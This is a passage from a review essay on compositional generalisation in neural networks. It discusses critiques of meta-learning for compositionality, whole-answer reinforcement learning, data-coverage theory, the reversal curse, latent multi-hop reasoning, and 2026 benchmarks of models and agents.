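A transformer with 5.7 million weights produced the exact grid in 78.3 per cent of test puzzles and averaged 86.7 per cent over four ways of dividing the data. On the same test, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 1.0 per cent, its reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.5 per cent at its low effort setting, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 2.7 per cent.

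This comparison is better evidence of the value of practice than of the limits of language models. The small network had trained on 82,908 episodes of this kind of puzzle, while the general-purpose models had not trained on the dataset. Those models also date from 2024 and early 2025. A fairer comparison is with a model with eight billion weights that had been adapted to grid puzzles and had won a 2024 competition on them. It scored 0.7 per cent without further training and 78.2 per cent after further training on the study examples from the test puzzles.

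The small network also depended on seeing intermediate steps. When Mondorf and colleagues removed the examples with two changes, its average accuracy fell to 21.0 per cent, with large differences between the four versions. Removing the examples with one change reduced it only to 75.3 per cent. If the network had learned a general way of applying one change after another, the examples with one change should have been enough.

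### How new were the test grammars?

Woydt and colleagues looked at the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation. They found that 179 used a combination of function rules that had already occurred in training, if we ignore which word had which meaning. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) later counted 178, plus 21 that combined familiar rule forms in a new way and one that contained a new form.

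A network could therefore do well on most of these grammars by recognising a familiar set of rules and working out which word went with which rule. That is still an achievement, but a smaller one than inferring new rules. The criticism does not apply to the grammar used to compare networks with humans, because Lake and Baroni had excluded from training both that grammar and every version of it made by reassigning its words and colours.

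High averages also hid some poor results. Woydt and colleagues ran Lake and Baroni's network ten times on each validation query, and in the worst episode it was right 41 per cent of the time. In that episode, one word meant "twice" and another meant "thrice". The only study example containing the first word also contained the second, and the network kept confusing them.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had called "perfectly systematic". They kept the grammar and study examples from the human experiment, generated 100 new queries, and tried each query with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 of the queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

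One of the difficult queries has the form "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". The network was right on 46 per cent of the assignments, although it could handle "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep" in the same grammars. Its accuracy was 62 per cent when the colour seen only in isolation was green, but 16 per cent when it was yellow. A rule that applies to any colour should not depend on such details.

Lake suggested that the fixed order of the study examples might have caused the failure. Shuffling them did raise accuracy on this query from 46 to 64 per cent, or from 70 to 86 per cent if one accepts a second way of grouping the words. The fixed order therefore explains part of the failure, but this also means that the order of the examples is another irrelevant detail that affects the answers.

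### Longer inputs and chains of rules

Willkomm and colleagues trained their own copy of the network and varied one property of the task at a time. As queries grew from two to eight words, accuracy on new queries fell from 98.4 to 64.5 per cent. All these lengths had occurred in training, and the network still reproduced at least 99 per cent of the study examples. Accuracy still declined with query length when the grammar and study examples stayed the same. An LSTM's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 10.5 per cent.

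Practice probably explains much of this, since 69 per cent of training queries had between two and four words. Beyond the training range, the transformer's accuracy fell to 16.3 per cent at nine words and below 1 per cent at ten. It had also learned never to output more than eight circles. Even when Willkomm and colleagues supplied the first eight circles of a longer correct answer, it assigned a probability of at least 0.98 to ending the output there.

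Their most damaging test for MLC involves two functions that each join what comes before them to what comes after. One is "kiki", which swaps the two sides. The other, which we can call "tufa", keeps them in order. Take this query, in a grammar where "kiki" applies last:

dax kiki wif tufa lug kiki zup

"Wif tufa lug" gives GREEN BLUE. The two uses of "kiki" then reverse the order of the three remaining pieces, so the answer is YELLOW, GREEN BLUE, RED. Willkomm and colleagues checked that the study examples allowed only one answer to each such query. The transformer got none of them right. About 80 per cent of its answers would have been correct if every function had been "kiki". In this example, that answer is YELLOW BLUE GREEN RED.

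The transformer could nevertheless do each part of the task. Willkomm and colleagues split such queries into two questions, one about the inner part and one about the final step with the correct inner result filled in. The transformer answered both correctly 98.8 per cent of the time. In the opposite arrangement, with "kiki" between two uses of "tufa" and "tufa" applying last, it answered both parts correctly every time but got only 2.6 per cent of the full queries right. A network that Lake and Baroni released, which was trained without the human-like errors, failed in the same way, so imitating human mistakes cannot be the cause.

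### What Lake and Baroni had already conceded

Lake and Baroni anticipated some of these failures in the original article. They wrote that MLC does not automatically handle forms of generalisation it has not practised, or concepts outside the range of its training episodes. They expected it to succeed when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the query is unlike the study examples. They also noted that the network cannot produce new symbols, and that nobody had tested it on the full complexity of natural language.

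This concession covers the collapse beyond eight words and several failures with new kinds of rule. The rules in Lake and Baroni's training grammars repeated or rearranged colours to produce two to eight circles. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, though less reliably for the higher numbers. It could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times. When they trained a new network without rules of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although its training had included both shorter and longer rules.

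Willkomm and colleagues also compared new combinations with new forms. The network scored 95 per cent on rules that paired familiar parts in a new way, close to its 96 per cent on pairings from training. But when a rule had a new form, such as a function word placed before its arguments instead of after the first one, accuracy was between 13 and 45 per cent, even though the network had seen just as many examples of these rules.

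The failure to chain "kiki" and "tufa" is harder to excuse, and Willkomm and colleagues count it against Lake and Baroni's central claim, because the lengths and the forms of the rules were all familiar. A defender could answer that such chains were rare in training, where 76.5 per cent of queries used at most one function, and that more practice with them would help. Irie and Lake's general argument, which predates these criticisms, lends this answer some support. Willkomm and colleagues reply that practising the chain would add one more familiar structure without enabling the network to derive it from its parts. They propose training on a wider range of episodes to see whether the failure disappears or just moves to longer chains, which would directly test Irie and Lake's position.

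Researchers also disagree about what kind of learning this is. Goodale and Mascarenhas consider MLC closer to pretraining than to meta-learning, because the network's weights never change during a new task. They contrast it with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which trains a network's starting weights so that a little further training on a new task works well. Unlike an MLC network, a MAML network can add new words to its vocabulary during that further training. Irie and Lake prefer methods like MLC because MAML learns only the starting weights, while their approach learns the whole procedure for learning from examples.

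Nobody has yet tested people on the chained queries or the new forms of rule that Willkomm and colleagues used. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would manage the tasks in their own study, and it is hard to imagine someone who can repeat a colour three times and five times but not four. Still, people answered about a fifth of the original queries incorrectly. The new results are clear evidence against the claim that the network applies its rules systematically, but less clear evidence against the claim that its behaviour is human-like. They also leave unanswered the older question of why systematicity should be guaranteed.

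### Rewarding the whole answer

MLC changes what a network trains on, while another approach changes how training scores its answers. In ordinary supervised training, a network predicts each token of the correct answer given the correct tokens before it, and receives a separate penalty for each prediction. An answer with one wrong action out of thirty therefore gets a good overall score, even though it carries out the command incorrectly.

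Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, scored complete answers instead. For each training input, the model generates eight answers. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it is entirely correct and 0 otherwise. The program then compares each reward *r* with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the group:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

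If two of the eight answers are correct, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too fast.

Fu and Liu applied this to Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (seven billion). The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly correct. In GeoQuery, the model turns questions about geography into database queries.

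| Test | Llama, token by token | Llama, whole answer | Qwen, token by token | Qwen, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new query templates | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

Whole-answer training was better in every case, though usually by only one to three percentage points. Fu and Liu also tried a reward that gave partial credit for using the right parts and for arranging them in the right pattern. It raised Llama's score on longer SCAN commands to 23.4 per cent but made little difference elsewhere, so most of the benefit comes from simply judging answers right or wrong.

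The largest gains came on longer commands, mainly those with answers of 24 to 26 actions, just beyond the training limit of 22. Performance on longer commands nevertheless remained poor. Even with the detailed reward, Llama placed 92 per cent of the pattern correctly on average but got fewer than a quarter of the answers entirely right.

Whole-answer training seems mainly to make models choose better among answers they could already produce. On longer SCAN commands, it raised Llama's single-attempt accuracy from 11.0 to 18.6 per cent in a separate test. But when the model had ten attempts and needed only one to be correct, it scored 23.8 per cent with either kind of training. The same thing happened on the hardest CFQ split, where the ten-attempt scores were 83.3 and 83.4 per cent.

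Part of the improvement came from less copying. When models trained token by token made mistakes, their answers contained more of the three-token sequences common in the training data. Whole-answer training reduced this tendency, so a correct but unusual combination was more likely to rank first.

The method also requires a model that sometimes answers correctly. If all eight answers are wrong, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Fu and Liu found that training this way from the start was unstable, so they first trained the model token by token. In Irie and Lake's terms, the reward improves the incentive but adds no practice with new combinations, because the training inputs still contain only old combinations.

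## How much of the space of combinations training must cover

Rewarding whole answers leaves open how many combinations the training inputs need to contain. The experiments on role-token bias and entropy showed that variety helps, but gave no way to predict which new combinations a network will get right. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) propose a way to predict this in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*.

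### When two fragments are interchangeable

Suppose an office assigns each team a room for each day, and a network has to learn the rooms from the records below. A person's first name and surname determine their team, and the team and the day determine the room, so room = f₂(f₁(first name, surname), day). The records don't include the teams.

| Training record | Room |
|---|---|
| Ann Lee, Monday | 4 |
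| Bob Ray, Monday | 4 |
| Ann Lee, Tuesday | 7 |
| Cat Fox, Wednesday | 2 |

All three people are in the same team, so the correct room for both Bob Ray and Cat Fox on Tuesday is 7. A learner can work this out for Bob because he and Ann had the same room on Monday and no record distinguishes them, so it can substitute Ann for Bob and use her Tuesday room. It has no such evidence for Cat, because none of Cat's records fall on the same day as anyone else's. Another record putting Ann in room 2 on Wednesday would provide that evidence.

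Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally *k*-equivalent if they occur in at least *k* shared contexts and give the same output in all of them. An input is in the *k*-coverage of the training data if a chain of swaps between functionally *k*-equivalent fragments connects it to a training input. "Bob Ray, Tuesday" is in the 1-coverage of these records but not the 2-coverage, which would require Ann and Bob to match on a second day. A higher *k* means stronger evidence that two fragments are interchangeable, since two different teams might use the same room on one day by coincidence.

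"Cat Fox, Tuesday" is a new combination of familiar parts by the usual standard, because the records contain a result that depends on Cat's team and also that team's room on Tuesday. Coverage is a stricter standard that depends only on the data, so a researcher can compute it before training any network. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation by these swaps alone, so it cannot generalise beyond coverage.

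They tested the idea on small transformers, using 50 tokens and random tables for f₁ and f₂. Random tables have no arithmetic rule to discover, so swapping is the main way to generalise. With 10,000 training examples, the networks learned test items sooner when more shared contexts supported them, and the least supported items lagged even after very long training. Items outside coverage stayed at chance, about 2 per cent, but they depended on table entries missing from training, which no learner could have inferred, so the differences among covered items are better evidence.

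In terms of the office example, name pairs with the same hidden team had similar vectors inside the network, and the vectors were more similar when the pairs shared more contexts. A causal intervention confirmed that the network used the clusters these vectors formed.

### How the data requirement grows

Chang and colleagues also proved how much data pattern matching needs in a two-step task like this one. Their theorem assumes *n* tokens, training examples drawn uniformly at random, and a learner that generalises within *k*-coverage. For large *n*, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner almost certainly handles every new combination of familiar table entries once the number of examples reaches about

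n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

For *k* of 2 or more, there are two-step tasks for which less data will almost certainly not be enough. The exponent of *n* is 2 for *k* = 1 and 2.25 for *k* = 2, and approaches 2.5 as *k* grows. Since there are *n*³ possible inputs, doubling the vocabulary multiplies the inputs by 8 but the data needed at *k* = 2 by only about 4.8. The share of possible inputs that training must cover therefore shrinks as the vocabulary grows, although the amount of data needed still rises steeply.

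To check this, Chang and colleagues looked for the smallest training set that brought accuracy on new combinations above 99 per cent soon after the network had mastered its training data. The measured exponent was 2.26. It stayed the same for transformers with between 68 million and 1.5 billion weights, and Mamba, a different architecture, also gave a value in the predicted range. The theory doesn't fix *k* for a real network, so any value from 2 to 2.5 would have been consistent with it. The more informative result is that size had no effect on the exponent, which suggests that a larger network cannot make up for missing combinations in this kind of task.

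Writing out intermediate results helps. The exponent for three-step tasks fell from 2.58 to 1.76 when the networks learned to output each intermediate value before the answer. With this training, the amount of data needed grew at nearly the same rate for tasks of two, three and five steps.

A small change to the task makes pattern matching fail almost entirely. If the room also depends directly on the surname, Ann Lee and Bob Ray are no longer interchangeable, and a learner can swap teammates only if they share a surname. Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. On the original task, networks switched from failing to succeeding when trained on around 20,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible examples. On the altered task, they still fell short with 50,000. Extremely long training raised accuracy to 96 per cent, but the network then had a separate state for each combination of team and surname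 instead of one state per team. Neither using larger networks nor having them write out their steps fully solved the problem.

### When more tasks are enough

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They built each task by choosing a few weight matrices, called modules, from a larger set and adding them to form a small network. A multilayer perceptron receives a description of the chosen modules and an input, and has to produce the small network's output for that input.

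The perceptrons did better on withheld tasks as the number of possible tasks grew. The number of training tasks they needed to score above 0.95 (where 1 is perfect) grew more slowly than the total. Larger perceptrons also did better when they had enough data, even though they had more room to memorise. It made little difference whether the description was a list of modules, an instruction in words or a set of examples, as long as the network was large enough.

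Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a perceptron can approximate any such family of tasks to within an error ε using on the order of 1/√ε + *M* neurons, where *M* is the number of modules. Memorising every task separately would take exponentially many neurons. The proof shows that a compact solution exists, and the experiments suggest that training often finds it, but it is still unknown when training is guaranteed to do so.

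This success requires that every module appear in training and that no group of modules appear only in combination with one another. If modules 1 to 4 never occur with modules 5 to 8, several rules fit all the training data but give different results for combining 2 with 6. Accuracy dropped when Redhardt and colleagues broke either condition. It also dropped when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

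A robot experiment suggests that the total number of possible combinations can matter as well as the share used in training. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots learned commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, and always trained on a third of the possible commands. They succeeded on 85.1 per cent of the unfamiliar commands when there were 180 possible commands, but on only 29 per cent when there were 48.

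### More images or more kinds of image

"More data" can mean more combinations or more examples of the same combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) separated the two by training image networks to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape.

When each property had three values and each value appeared in two training combinations, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations but often failed on new ones. For example, accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78 percentage points when the digits appeared in new colours. When each value appeared in only one training combination, accuracy still fell by 60 to 80 points, even with four times as many images.

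Adding combinations worked much better. Networks trained on less than a tenth of the combinations performed at chance on the rest. Accuracy reached 60 to 80 per cent in the middle of the range, and passed 90 per cent on most datasets once training included more than three quarters. Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its score on the test combinations, so these figures are biased upwards.

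The networks that generalised well had nearly additive representations, in which the vector for a red square is a vector for red plus a vector for square. This makes unseen combinations predictable:

green square = green circle + red square − red circle

Uselis and colleagues proved that if the representation is exactly additive and the vectors are sufficiently independent, training on two combinations per value is enough for a linear classifier to generalise to all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100. The proof also assumes that shared values link the training combinations into one group, which is similar to Redhardt and colleagues' second condition.

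Addition is sufficient here because each image has one object and a colour can never fill the role of a shape. With several objects in an image, the network would again face the binding problem of tracking which colour belongs to which shape. The proof also reduces the number of combinations needed in training by less than it seems to, since networks trained from scratch became strongly additive only after seeing most of the combinations.

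Pretraining might provide that structure in advance. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP and DINO, two families of large image models, using two combinations per value. The best model exceeded 90 per cent on at least one property in every dataset but did worse on other properties, so the models' representations are only partly additive. Gaps in their training data may be one reason. In LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, plausible pairs such as "melted apple" are rare or absent.

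### New sequences that compute old functions

A test can contain new combinations that require only what the network learned in training. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, studied sequences of operations on strings. For instance, one operation sorts the letters and another returns the most frequent letter. Applying these two in either order gives the same result, so a network trained on one order has already learned the answers for the other. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence. It holds between whole functions, whereas functional equivalence holds between inputs to a single function.

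Pruthi and colleagues first used six random letter substitutions, for which no two sequences computed the same function. Transformers trained only on final outputs scored zero on new sequences of every length from two to six operations. When they padded the sequences with an operation that does nothing, the score became nearly perfect, because copies of the same sequence with different padding could appear in both the training and test sets.

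With ordinary string operations, accuracy was 4 per cent when no test sequence had an equivalent in training and 70 per cent when all of them did. Pruthi and colleagues counted two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same output on at least 1 per cent of random strings. When they required agreement on 95 per cent, accuracy on test sequences with no equivalent in training was 84 per cent, so even fairly loose equivalences help a network.

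Transformers trained to write each intermediate result were almost perfect on new sequences of the same length as those in training, but failed on much longer or shorter ones. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this mainly to module coverage, or how closely the positions and neighbours of each operation in the test match those in training. They measured the mismatch in positions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where *p* and *q* are an operation's frequencies at a given position in the test and in training. Accuracy fell steadily as this divergence rose, with or without written steps.

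Pruthi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B when it predicted the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Further training on other programs for the same function improved accuracy substantially, even with the function names disguised. Further training without such programs helped very little. Real programs differ in many ways at once, so the researchers do not claim that the programs' equivalence accounts for the whole improvement.

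### Why the conclusions differ

| Study | How the parts combine | What mainly determined success |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | One arbitrary table feeds into another | How many contexts interchangeable fragments share |
| Redhardt and colleagues | Weight matrices add together | The number of tasks, if every module appears and the modules are linked |
| Uselis and colleagues | One object has two separate properties | The share of combinations in training |
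| Pruthi and colleagues | Each operation acts on the result of the last | Whether training included an equivalent sequence, if the network writes no steps |

The most important difference is probably whether modules are added together or applied in sequence. When they are added, what a network learns about a module in some tasks also applies in the others. In a sequence, the network has to compute the first result and then use it as input to a second operation. Pruthi and colleagues' networks had been trained on every operation but still scored zero when they had to do this without writing out intermediate results.

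"Scale" also means different things in these studies. Redhardt and colleagues added new tasks, while Uselis and colleagues tried, unsuccessfully, adding more images of old combinations, so their findings are compatible. *-CFQ had already reported something in between for database queries: more training data kept reducing errors, but new combinations remained difficult at every training-set size. Chang and colleagues' theorem is also less pessimistic than it may sound, since it allows a network to master all the new combinations from a shrinking fraction of them.

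These results are hard to apply to a language model because, as Redhardt and colleagues say, the rules that generate real data are mostly unknown.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Language models also have to recombine facts stored in their weights. A model trained on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" can complete "Tom Smith's wife is" but may fail on "Mary Stone's husband is". Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse and described it as learning "A is B" without learning "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this shorthand can mislead, because swapping the names while keeping the same relation is not always valid. A fair test needs the inverse relation, such as "husband of" for "wife of".

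Chang and colleagues see the reversal curse as a limit of pattern matching, which cannot extend to the reversed relation without evidence in the training data. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model. Training on forward facts alone updates one block of a weight matrix, but reversed questions depend on another block, which stays at zero. The right answer to a reversed question therefore scores no higher than the wrong ones.

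Real models also train on many facts stated in both directions, so in principle they could learn the general rule. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) investigated why models don't. They trained transformers on facts about two groups of invented entities. The training data contained both directions of every fact about the first group, but only one direction of each fact about the second. They then tested the transformers on the missing direction.

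Ordinary transformers learned to reverse facts when each entity had its own vector. Their mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98. A model that always ranked the right answer first would score 1, and one that always ranked it second would score 0.5. When entities had two-token names, such as a first name and a surname, accuracy was 0.0 per cent. The transformers could evidently learn the rule, and the difficulty came from having to work with names.

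Wang and Sun suggest two causes, the first of which is inconsistency. A transformer recognises "Mary Stone" as a subject in its lower layers and prepares to output her name in its upper layers, but nothing forces it to use related vectors for the two. This resembles an atomic code. Wang and Sun call it a failure of binding, but by binding they mean linking different representations of the same entity, not recording which role it fills.

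The second cause is entanglement, or interference between entities during learning. Let *a* and *b* be the vectors for two entities, and let α and β be the activations of the units that produce them. If g_a and g_b are the gradients of the error with respect to these vectors, a training step of size η changes *a* by

Δa = −η‖α‖² g_a − η(α·β) g_b

The first term is the intended correction. The second is a correction meant for *b*, and it disappears only if the two sets of activations do not overlap. Entities with similar names, such as Tom Smith and Tom Stone, tend to activate the same units, so learning about one disturbs what the network stores about the other.

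To reduce inconsistency, Wang and Sun trained a network to predict the next entity's internal vector instead of its name. It then learned to reverse facts fairly well, but did worse with more layers or when more entities shared each name token. With 20 entities per token, some deeper networks scored close to zero. Widening the network helped only slightly. A memory layer that gives each name almost its own storage helped much more, even though the comparison network had nearly the same effective number of weights. Adding the memory layer to an ordinary transformer did not help, which supports Wang and Sun's view that inconsistency is the main obstacle.

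These experiments are good evidence for the two causes in small networks. Wang and Sun acknowledge that the design is limited as a general remedy, because it requires knowing where the network represents each entity and assumes that every name refers to a different entity.

One simpler way to improve performance on reversed questions is to train a model to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that this works only if training explicitly makes the model predict the first entity as well as the second. Their evidence suggests that the model then stores a separate fact for each direction rather than a single reversible representation.

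### Two-step questions

A two-step question requires a model to combine two facts. For example, to say which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model has to find the year and then the host. It can write down the year first if it is allowed to write out its reasoning, but if it has to answer immediately, it must do both steps internally, which researchers call latent reasoning.

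A correct answer to a two-step question is weak evidence that a model combined two facts, because it may have learned a direct association between the starting point and the answer, such as an actor and a country. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have occurred together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided the problem by teaching invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models answered two-step questions about these facts well when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, they failed to combine two invented facts, though they could succeed when one of the two was a real fact they already knew. Real facts usually appear in many more training contexts, so this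 difference is consistent with an effect of coverage, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

One possible cause is timing. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier research in which models correctly retrieved the intermediate answer but their later layers often did not use it. Models can also fail when the prompt supplies the facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that linked people born in the same year. Every model repeated a birth year from a prompt with at least 99 per cent accuracy. On the two-step version, where guessing gives 33 per cent, only transformers with eight billion weights reached about 50 per cent, and most of that advantage disappeared after the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

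Larger commercial models do better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested them on real facts that are unlikely to occur together, such as by asking which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which someone died. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of the two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 60 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34 per cent on three-step questions, and no model did much better than chance on four-step questions. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini include a boost from adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the question, which gives a model more tokens to process but no information. Gemini's score may be too high, since Greenblatt could not completely rule out hidden reasoning.

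Much of the difficulty seems to be retrieving stored facts partway through a chain. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated them, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two- and three-step questions and over 75 per cent of the four-step ones.

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could manage longer chains of stored facts. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …* (Subramani, 2026) compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, without allowing either model to write out its reasoning. In one group of questions, the models had to identify the inventor a city's airport was named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani then described the city more and more indirectly.

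| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Each percentage comes from only 20 or 50 attempts, but Subramani invented many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports scores of 100 per cent for Astra and 63 per cent for GPT-5.5 on a separate lookup test with chains of up to ten steps, also without written reasoning.

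Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from a looped design, which passes information through the same layers more than once. If an intermediate answer emerges too late on the first pass, the model could use it to retrieve the next fact on the second. This would address the timing problem, but nobody has yet traced Astra's internal states to check whether it happens.

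## How current models and agents handle new combinations

In tests of two-step questions, models usually have to answer without writing anything first. In ordinary use, they can reason at length, search the web and run programs. Working this way, the best models of 2026 solve many problems that have no published solution. They are less reliable when they must answer easy questions correctly every time, and some models still identify a property correctly but assign it to the wrong thing.

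### New physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from physicists. Each has a definite answer that is hard to guess, and a world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The researchers gave the problems to five agents. An agent is a language model together with a harness, the program that controls what goes into each call to the model and what happens to the output.

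| Model in the agent | Solved with web search | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Many of the physicists created their problem by changing some parameters of a calculation from one of their recent papers. The agent had to find or remember the method, then apply it to values the paper had not used. One problem adapts a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions to four, and Gemini and GLM reused formulas that hold only in five. Even Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake on another problem, using the starting data from a related paper instead of the data given in the prompt.

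GPT-6 Astra avoided both errors. With web search, it failed only one problem, which no agent solved. That problem was loosely worded and required working backwards from a curve to its equation. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of Astra's other answers wrong, but then checked and found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

Each agent attempted the problems only once in each condition, so differences of a few problems mean little. Some of the physicists had also used AI tools to work out their answers, so the answers could have leaked. The agents scored similarly with and without web search, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. The techniques were therefore familiar to them, and mainly the adaptation was new. Memorised solutions cannot explain everything, however, since AI agents have also solved some open mathematical problems.

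### Sixteen correct answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably models solve easy problems, rather than whether they can solve hard ones. It gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change a picture's layout, but require the same reasoning.

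Every model answered every question six times. The strictest score for a family of four questions is the chance that four randomly chosen attempts at each question are all correct, sixteen answers in total. If *c* of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance for that question is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *c*. This is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for three or fewer. The family's score is the product of the four questions' chances.

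The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on single attempts but averaged 85.8 per cent on the strict score. The table shows the strict scores of four of the 18 models on three types of question.

| Model | Single attempts | Strict score | Mathematics and symbols | Reasoning and language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
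| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 25.6 | 30.0 | 52.2 | 21.3 |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, its chance of sixteen correct answers in a row would have been about 70 per cent (0.978¹⁶). It did better because its errors recurred on the same questions. Its scores imply that it nearly always failed about a dozen of the 544 questions, spread over roughly ten families, and nearly always answered the others correctly. Most models were less predictable. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got right.

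Failures also depended heavily on the particular variant. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any failure had failures on only one variant. Models from different companies often failed the same one. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three variants together produced 11 wrong answers in 324 attempts.

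This resembles the behaviour of Lake and Baroni's network, whose accuracy on one kind of query depended on which colour a word stood for. But the four questions in a family may not be equally hard. Kelly and colleagues checked that the variants had the same logic, but they tested people only on the originals, so an awkward picture in a variant might also have misled people. They also kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it, so the failure rates do not apply to everyday questions. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly without tools, and nobody has measured how often a person would get sixteen in a row.

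About 73 per cent of wrong answers were visual perception errors, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. The six lowest-ranked models produced roughly two thirds of the wrong answers, so this percentage mainly describes weaker models. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on vision as on reasoning and language.

In another 8 per cent of wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the version it was given. For example, it might repeat the textbook answer to a riddle whose crucial condition had been changed. These errors are the closest in this test to a failure of systematic generalisation, because the model responded to a familiar whole without accounting for a changed part.

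More reasoning helps much less with pictures than with symbols. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematics and symbols, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on vision.

Earlier models were also inconsistent when the wording of a mathematical statement changed. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine of them on equivalent versions of the same theorems. On a harder set, where accuracy ranged from 38 to 81 per cent, every model had an "invariance gap" of at least 17 per cent. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, had the smallest gaps. The physics problems with changed parameters are a harder test of a similar ability. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on them suggests that the best models now handle such changes well when they have time and tools.

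### Who did what to whom

Swapping the roles in a sentence can produce an implausible meaning, as in "The cocktail blended the bartender". A reader who relies on what usually happens will assume that the bartender did the blending. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) tested whether models from 2024 and 2025 make this mistake. They also inserted sums between the words and asked the models to solve the sums before answering questions about the sentence.

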